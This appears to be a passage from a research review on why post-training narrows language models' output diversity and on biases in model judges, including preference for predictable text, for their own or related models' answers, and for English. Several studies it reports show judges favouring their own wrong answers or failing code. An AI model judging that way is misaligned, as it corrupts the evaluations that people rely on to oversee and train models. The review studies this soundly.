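The fitted α can't go directly into this formula, because the regression used average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For an answer of n tokens, the total is n times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/n on the total.

With β = 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives γ = 6.7 and raises joke A's share to 97%. If the jokes were 200 tokens long, converting 0.57 first would give γ = 1.03, and the shares would still be 50%, 30% and 20% to the nearest percentage point.

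The bias can still do harm, because long texts can differ in probability by far more than these jokes do. HelpSteer answers one standard deviation apart differ by about 0.62 nats per token, which multiplies the more typical answer's odds of winning a comparison by 1.42. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply that answer's odds of being generated instead of the other by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33, on top of any lead it already had. The effect on diversity therefore depends on how widely the good answers to a prompt vary in typicality, which α doesn't measure. Real training may stop well short of the optimum.

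A further complication is that the derivation uses π_ref for two models that usually differ in practice. Typicality is measured with a base model, but the penalty normally holds the trained model close to its supervised fine-tuned version. Keeping them separate gives

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Say the fine-tuned model gives the three jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the base model gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. With α = β, the result is 34%, 31% and 34%, so the same bias makes the output more varied. It reliably narrows the output only when the two models assign high probability to similar answers.

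### Narrowing without typicality bias

The usual objective can narrow a model even when α is zero. In the three-joke example, joke B would earn a reward 0.3 higher than the others if raters preferred it to each of them 57% of the time. With β = 0.1, its odds would then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its share would go from 30% to 90%. Joke B was not the most typical of the three, so a model that keeps telling the same joke is not in itself evidence of typicality bias.

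GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, often specify a narrow target. Under the formula, equal rewards leave the proportions among correct answers unchanged, so if the starting model writes one solution a thousand times as often as another, the trained model will too.

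*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. A model could meet that standard and still tell a particular joke only once in a billion requests, so the proof doesn't rule out narrowing.

Another explanation, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already described collapse as a flaw in the standard reinforcement learning objective.

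These accounts explain narrowing without a biased rater, but typicality bias could still add to it. When responses get equal rewards, the optimal model produces them in the same proportions as the starting model, but a reward biased toward typical text would shift those proportions further toward the responses that were already more likely. A bias shared by many raters would also push different models in the same direction, which random quirks in the preference data would not.

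### Diversity falls before preference training

Typicality bias in preference data can affect a model only once it trains on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity at each training stage of Tulu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B. They had the models continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, the preference training.

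The larger drop, 24.6 points, came before preference training. The proportional drops were similar, since fine-tuning removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 48% of what was left. Preference training mattered in this test, but the raters' bias can't explain the first drop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can limit diversity, and describe typicality bias as making other causes worse.

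Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. RL-Zero is trained from the base model by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, without fine-tuning or DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

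| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning data probably explain much of the difference between Think and Instruct. Think was trained on reasoning written by only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and then trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Instruct therefore had more diversity to lose when DPO began.

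Human raters can't have directly caused Instruct's 23-point loss. The DPO data used Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as preferable to a weaker model's, and Instruct also trained on comparisons judged by GPT models. The GPT judges may have their own typicality bias, but that would be a different cause from human readers' psychology.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity without a KL penalty, so maximising reward doesn't always cause a rapid collapse. It also learned less, solving 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. On the same problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in a single stage of reinforcement learning. The reward there depended on checkable answers, so raters' taste played no part.

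### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Some loss of diversity is welcome. When a base model gives 16 different answers to an arithmetic problem, most of them must be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On tests of instruction following, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of the correct answers. The remaining share was 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

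Stories have no correct answer to check against. Karouzos and colleagues calculated that the base model's 16 stories had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different ones, while those from Think and Instruct had only as much as about 2.6. Yet a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Think might be a reasonable choice for a reader who wants one good story, but it would be a worse choice for a magazine editor who needs 16.

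The narrowing also affected ideas more than wording. Think's stories grew more similar in meaning, but their measured variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If training had simply sharpened the base model, variety in wording should have fallen too. The rise may have occurred because the base model repeated itself at the fairly low temperature of 0.6, which would have made its starting score unusually low.

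### Does preference training ever do most of the damage?

Results from other models differ on which training stage reduces diversity. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, at three stages of training. Each version answered every question from a test of common misconceptions ten times, and Liu grouped answers that used similar word pairs. The base model's ten answers never all fell into one group. This happened on 1.5% of questions after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO, rather than fine-tuning, causes the collapse in diversity.

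The model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, also dropped, from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after fine-tuning and then, more sharply, to 0.776 after DPO. But the collapse was slight, since the answers to 96% of questions still fell into more than one group after DPO. The preference data were GPT-4 judgments from UltraFeedback, so this again does not test human raters.

How much a model appears to narrow also depends on the measure and the task. In Liu's test, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model gave ten similar answers to only 0.5% of questions after full training, although the 70-billion-parameter version had lost most of its diversity on poems. Ten answers can say the same thing in different words, and a factual question allows less variety than a poem does.

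Preference training can also leave diversity intact. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted answers as different only if they differed in a way that mattered for the task. In its experiments, further preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generally raised reward while this diversity held steady or increased. But the model had already been post-trained, so much of the narrowing may have happened earlier. The added variety was also undesirable on questions with one right answer.

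### Fine-tuning can move diversity either way

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, so its effect should depend on how varied those examples are. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes, looking at features such as the main character's name, the setting and the genre. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but usually less varied with size among the instruction-tuned versions.

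In fine-tuning experiments by Springer and colleagues, models that fitted the training examples more closely were less diverse, and adding examples reduced diversity further. They propose that the examples cover a narrower range of ideas than the pretraining data, and that larger models learn this narrower range more accurately. This would explain the collapse in diversity without any role for a reward model or raters.

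*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about adding data. It divides how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and below 1 means it is too varied. In the joke example, γ = 2 raises the chance of a match from 38% to 50%, a ratio of 1.3 relative to the original model.

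On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough human responses brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity in code structure, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

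The two results are compatible if more examples bring a model closer to the variety of their source, whether that source is narrow or a varied human population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a general version of this. The difference between the model's and the target's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so it must shrink to zero as the model learns the target. With limited data, the model can be either narrower or more varied than the target.

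The theorem does not establish whether the target is any good. A company could fine-tune a model on thousands of examples written by one other model, reproduce their diversity perfectly and still get an assistant that tells everyone the same joke, if the examples themselves have little variety.

### Do models converge on what was already typical?

If typicality bias drives the collapse, the sharpening formula implies that preference training should reduce variety and also push a model towards text to which a base model already assigns high probability.

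Nik Khah and Bahreini collected 20 stories for each of ten prompts from every training stage of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They measured the stories' average surprise per token under the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, surprise was lower than for stories from the same family's base model, by 9.2% in OLMo-2 and 24.9% in Zephyr. After DPO the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so preference training did not make the stories more predictable than they were after supervised fine-tuning.

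Relative to its base model, however, each family's fully trained model assigned higher probability to the DPO stories than to the fine-tuned ones. DPO therefore seems to have moved these models towards a style of their own, partly shared with other assistants, rather than further towards generally predictable text. The models are small, and a base model from another family is only a proxy for π_ref, but simple sharpening does not easily explain the result.

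Hamilton and Mimno found a more striking mismatch. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story without giving them a topic. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, and half featured a lighthouse. They then counted the same words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The figures are occurrences per million words.

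| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

If post-training had only amplified common story elements, we would expect common names and places in models' stories, but the name Elara hardly occurs in human fiction. However, a base model might still assign Elara a high probability after the bare request "Write a story", even if the name is rare overall.

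The 11 words were also uncommon in post-training, where only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share of stories containing them rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This is consistent with fine-tuning introducing a pattern and later stages amplifying it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves these harmless stories as a safe choice, but they didn't test this.

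Human typicality bias may still contribute to mode collapse, especially when people supply the preferences. To measure how much, researchers could train two copies of the same fine-tuned model on human comparisons, using the comparisons unchanged for the first copy. For the second, they would weight the comparisons so that the more typical answer wins exactly half the time among pairs matched for correctness, clarity and length. If raters' preference for familiar text narrows models, the second copy should produce more varied answers of the same quality.

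## Do model judges prefer text they find predictable?

Model judges now make many comparisons that people used to make. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 tended to choose the more typical answer, but that may be because the better answers were more typical. Research on this question grew out of the narrower observation that judges seem to favour their own answers.

### The familiarity explanation

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured self-preference on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. The difference, a self-preference score of 0.52, was the largest among eight judges, three of which had slightly negative scores.

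An unbiased judge can score high on that measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose its answer was better in 97% of them, and people voted for the worse answer 10% of the time. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with 99.7% of the votes for GPT-4 and 22% of the votes against it, for a score of 0.78.

The study's explanation of self-preference, that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, is easier to test. The test compared judges with people:

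1. Compute each answer's perplexity under the judge, given the question, and take the difference between the two answers.
2. Group pairs that have similar differences.
3. Within each group, compare how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer.

The human votes control for quality, because people should also favour predictable answers if those answers are better. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency, and one figure caption lists Dolly as a second exception. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, all the judges except StableLM and Dolly chose similarly whether or not they had written one of the answers, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

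The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they didn't test the explanation on the model with the strongest self-preference. The explanation also fits poorly with one of the four open models, built on Pythia, which favoured predictable text and had lower perplexity on its own answers than on others', yet slightly underrated its own. Human votes control only for qualities that people and the judge weigh equally. Longer answers, for example, tend to have lower perplexity per token, so a judge that overrates length could appear to overrate predictability.

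### Judges favour their relatives

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect between related models, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

A Qwen judge may favour Qwen because Qwen's answers are better, so comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is not enough to measure family bias. The table shows the average share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

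| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first column of numbers with the last is a fairer test of bias than comparing it with the second, because the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Yi's answers were the weakest, but Yi's judge supported them 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The difference between the first two columns makes Yi look unbiased and Qwen look strongly biased, by 16 points.

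In symbols, let judge j's support for family c be

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. Both terms average to zero across families, and γ also averages to zero across judges. For family f, comparing candidates under one judge gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which includes the strength of the answers. Comparing judges on one candidate gives (4/3)γ_ff, which doesn't. With this correction, every family received extra support from its own judge, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average was 6.7.

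Same-family answers were also much more predictable to the judge. Their average log-probability was −0.69 nats per token, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Awuni and colleagues used a regression to predict a judge's support from family membership, controlling for length, style and estimated quality. The family coefficient was 0.299, an odds ratio of 1.35. When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, an odds ratio of 1.12.

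Awuni and colleagues call the result descriptive, meaning it does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family bias. A common cause could produce the same pattern. If a company trains its models to give cautious, well-organised answers, such answers may be predictable to its judge, which may also have learned to rate them highly. Controlling for predictability would then reduce the family coefficient in the regression even if predictability influenced no verdict. Predictability may also reflect aspects of real quality that the other controls miss.

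Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when another predictor is added, even if the two predictors are unrelated. That usually moves them away from zero, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. The log-probabilities covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Human judgments suggest that differences in quality don't fully explain the family effect. On 248 pairs where two human raters agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the regression changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. But the raters agreed on just two-thirds of the pairs they saw, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

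Swapping the order of the answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. This kind of random variation therefore can't explain Gemma's rate of 78.8%, but position bias could. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content, would reverse its verdict at about that rate. Reversed pairs counted as ties, so the 6.7-point average may understate the family preference in more stable judgments.

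### Votes for wrong answers

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer. They measured the probability that the judge voted for that answer over a better one from a reference model. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second.

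| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. Judges differed widely. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test in the table, seven of 11 models still showed a significant self-preference, and larger Qwen models still showed one on several tasks.

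A judge model that wrongly picks option B may favor any answer that picks B. Its own answer would then get extra votes for its content, while another model's different mistake would not. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

The replacement-answer baseline is a good test of self-preference but a weak test of whether a judge favours predictable text. A judge that favours predictable text from any source may favour the replacement answer for the same reason, so subtracting the baseline would remove much of this effect along with the judge's ordinary errors. A small remainder is therefore compatible with a strong preference for predictable text.

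Even exact grading criteria don't eliminate self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges predicted whether programs would pass particular tests, and running the programs gave the true answer. Eight of 12 judges were significantly more likely to approve their own failing code than failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but this ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all tests.

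That ratio could have causes besides familiarity. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging and miss the same bug. This would also explain why self-preference persisted on programming tasks among answers that were highly predictable to each judge.

On ordinary questions, wording affects how biased model judges are. *Beyond the Surface* measured this bias relative to the verdicts of a panel of strong models. When another model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Rewriting changes how predictable an answer is, but it also removes habits of tone and layout, so the experiment supports familiarity as a cause of the bias but doesn't isolate its effect.

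### A preference that models share

Judges might favour text written by language models in general rather than just their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by re-analysing a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had produced the model-written descriptions, so Żatuchin could test whether a judge chose its own model's text more often than expected. The expected rate accounted for how attractive that text was to all the judges and how strongly that judge favoured model-written text in general.

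| Descriptions | Judge chose its own model's text over a human's | Judge chose another model's text over a human's |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Across 21,828 pooled trials, the extra support for a judge's own model was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. The models shared a far larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, with every model choosing them over the human ones 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

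This result fits a broad version of the familiarity explanation, in which models trained on similar material find one another's writing predictable. Since nobody measured the descriptions' perplexity, it fits a shared preference for polish or enthusiasm equally well. The result is also consistent with Awuni and colleagues' family effect. Their judges chose between two model-written answers, so a general preference for model-written text couldn't decide the outcome.

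### Newer judges still favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and then each ranked the eight answers with authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed that answer. The gap was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

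Part of the gap arises because the other judges push this answer down when they promote their own. If all judges promoted their own answers equally, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22-position gap, leaving about 1.07 positions.

The gap could come from differences in the judges' standards, but not from some models writing better answers than others, because every judge ranked the same answers. A model that gives completeness the most weight will tend to write complete answers and also rank them highly, while another may favor brevity. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known which rankings are closer to expert opinion. The study also didn't measure perplexity, so familiarity is only one possible explanation.

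### Identical text, different labels

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. In another experiment, information about authorship had a much stronger effect and increased self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing prose. Each model picked 20 from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

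Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets an average of 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most of the judges also rated Kimi's sets highly, so its apparent self-preference partly reflected good choices. After controls for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With those judges included, it was 0.18 points and statistically significant, but it was not significant in an analysis that let the effect vary between judges.

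The researchers then told the judge that a set was either its own selection or another language model's. The true source made no significant difference, but the "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points. Six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

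Predictability can't explain why the same set gets different scores under different labels, so displayed authorship must be a separate source of bias. The wording of the labels may explain why Ansari and colleagues found so little effect. The label "your own selection" identifies which set is supposed to be the judge's, but a judge may not recognise a model's name as its own.

Chae and colleagues also take the unlabelled result as evidence against familiarity, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This evidence is weaker, because a model might often choose the same ingredients without the list of sentences being especially predictable to it, particularly since the researchers shuffled the sentences. They didn't measure perplexity, and a familiarity effect in prose could depend on word choice and phrasing, which this task held constant.

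### English answers at equal perplexity

Judges often prefer answers in English, and a preference for predictable text might explain why. Models see far more English than Yoruba in training, so an English answer may be easier for them to predict. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language.

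In the main example, the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared English and Chinese answers. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge still leaned more towards answers in English. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved its predictions, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

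This shows that perplexity as measured doesn't explain the whole language bias, but perplexity was difficult to measure. Zhou and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer to match the judge's usual way of responding, then calculated perplexity over the part containing the answer. Random errors in that process would weaken the measured effect of perplexity, so more of the bias would be attributed to language. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because the same word may be one token in English and several in Yoruba.

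### Does training teach judges to prefer predictable stories?

The comparisons so far used finished models. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead tested judges from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose stories had become more predictable after fine-tuning. If the same training also taught the models to reward predictable stories, they would favour the kind of story they had learned to write.

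Each version of the models judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave every judge two stories and the start of a sentence naming the better one. They then read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Finally, they fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

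where p is the probability of choosing one story over the other and surprise is the story's average negative log-probability per token. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant.

The researchers also tested whether each judge could do the task at all. They paired intact stories with copies whose words were in random order, and required a judge to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. They ran the test twice, asking once which story was "better" and once which was "more creative".

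| Judge | b when asked which is better | Chose intact story as better | Chose intact story as more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

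The preference for predictable stories barely changed with training. The OLMo-2 base judge had a slope of −0.057, and the stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token. That made it about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, compared with about 2.8 points after all its training. The estimates for Zephyr leaned towards less predictable stories throughout.

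These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten writing prompts. The researchers calculated that the preference could have grown by up to 2.7 points for an average pair, and up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability, without their detecting it. OLMo-2's original preference was about 2.7 points, so it could have doubled.

Training changed the effects of story length and order more clearly. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges in both families put more weight on length than their base models did. When asked which was better, Zephyr increasingly favoured longer stories and OLMo-2 shorter ones. The order of the stories also mattered more after training. On the creativity question, swapping them changed the OLMo-2 base judge's probability by 15 points on average and the final judge's by 37. For Zephyr, the change grew from 15 points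 to 21.

The word "creative" caused the most obvious failure. Every trained judge failed the scrambled-text test with it, although both base models passed. Most of the trained judges chose "A" in both orders. Zephyr after SFT preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. A judge that strongly preferred predictable text would have chosen the unscrambled text. The prompt's grammatical error, "more better", didn't explain the contrast, since both SFT judges also passed when the grammar was correct.

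This study tested whether training adds a preference for predictable text, rather than whether judges have one. OLMo-2's slight preference was already present in the base model. *Beyond the Surface* likewise found self-preference in base models, and in one comparison it fell from 25.6 percentage points in the base Llama-3.1-8B to 0.2 in the instruction-trained version. However, Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges never read stories by their own model family, so the results don't directly measure self-preference. Larger models may also behave differently.

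### Less predictable stories that fell apart

In the main experiment, each pair contained stories from two different stages of training, and later stories were usually more predictable. A judge that favoured less predictable stories would therefore look much like one that favoured stories from earlier stages. To separate the two preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three methods of using the final Zephyr model to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability.

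When asked for an improbable story, the model wrote melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms that was, if anything, slightly more predictable than its ordinary stories.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token but made the stories less coherent. The two researchers, who didn't know how each story had been made, rated four high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and gave all four ordinary stories a 5. One high-temperature story described a river on a map, then said that the river had not existed for centuries and asked why it was missing from the map.

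The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The gap was smaller, at 0.18 nats, and the researchers read the pair with the widest gap from each of four prompts. Two of the less predictable stories scored 4 and 4.5, but the other two scored 1 and 2 because their plots contradicted themselves.

The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a model judge that chose the predictable stories might have been right. Eight pairs are too few for a general conclusion, particularly when half were chosen as extreme cases and the raters had designed the experiment. But the stories failed the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers never showed these pairs to a model judge.

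### Bias or good judgment?

A judge's preference for predictable text is a bias only when it goes beyond what quality justifies. Neither the judge's overall rate of picking predictable text nor its overall agreement with people can show this. Suppose that in 100 pairs of stories, the more predictable one is better 75 times. A judge that reads for quality but makes random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs would be right 75 times, and so would a judge that always picks the more predictable story.

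| | Reads for quality, with random mistakes | Always picks the more predictable story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the predictable story is better | 56 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Correct when the unusual story is better | 19 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but the second will never recognise when an unusual story is better. Real judges may fall somewhere between them. When a judge can't assess quality directly, predictability is a useful clue because incoherent text is usually hard to predict. Relying on it can make the judge more accurate on average while concentrating its mistakes on original work.

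If people also overrate familiar text, as the HelpSteer ratings suggest they may, a judge that matches human raters will share their bias. The test in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares judges with human raters, so it can show whether judges favor such text more than people do, but not how much either group overrates it relative to its quality.

A direct test needs pairs of texts whose relative quality is known independently of how familiar they are. An unbiased judge should pick the more predictable text about half the time when the two are equally good, and the less predictable one when it is better. Factual questions can supply such pairs. A judge asked why summers are warmer than winters should prefer an unfamiliar but correct explanation about the angle of sunlight in Oslo to the familiar but false claim that the Earth is closer to the sun. For stories, the unusual examples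 must be coherent, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest getting them from stronger models or from human writers whose work other people have rated.

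## Can automatic evaluation recognise unusual work that is good?

Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't complete their test because the less predictable stories their model wrote tended to be incoherent. Human writers are another source of unusual stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of amateur fiction from Reddit. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 20 stories for other prompts in the collection.

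A group of 115 readers, who didn't know which stories were written by humans, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same, using a separate request for each dimension. Each request included a definition of the dimension, whereas the small judges in the last section were given no definition of words such as "creative".

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
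|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity (overall) | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
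| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

Readers rated the two sets similarly. Only authenticity and elaboration showed significant differences, both in favour of the AI stories, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for 11 comparisons. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on every dimension. On six dimensions it gave all 100 of them full marks, so it couldn't have picked out the best. Usefulness is the exception, perhaps because its definition asks whether a story fits the original request, which the judge never saw.

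This is better described as a preference for model-written text in general, like the one Żatuchin found in product descriptions. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories.

The readers' judgments have weaknesses too. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings on average. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and those who preferred to read in Italian were given the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. The model's translation may have removed some of what made the human stories different.

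### Which stories surprise people?

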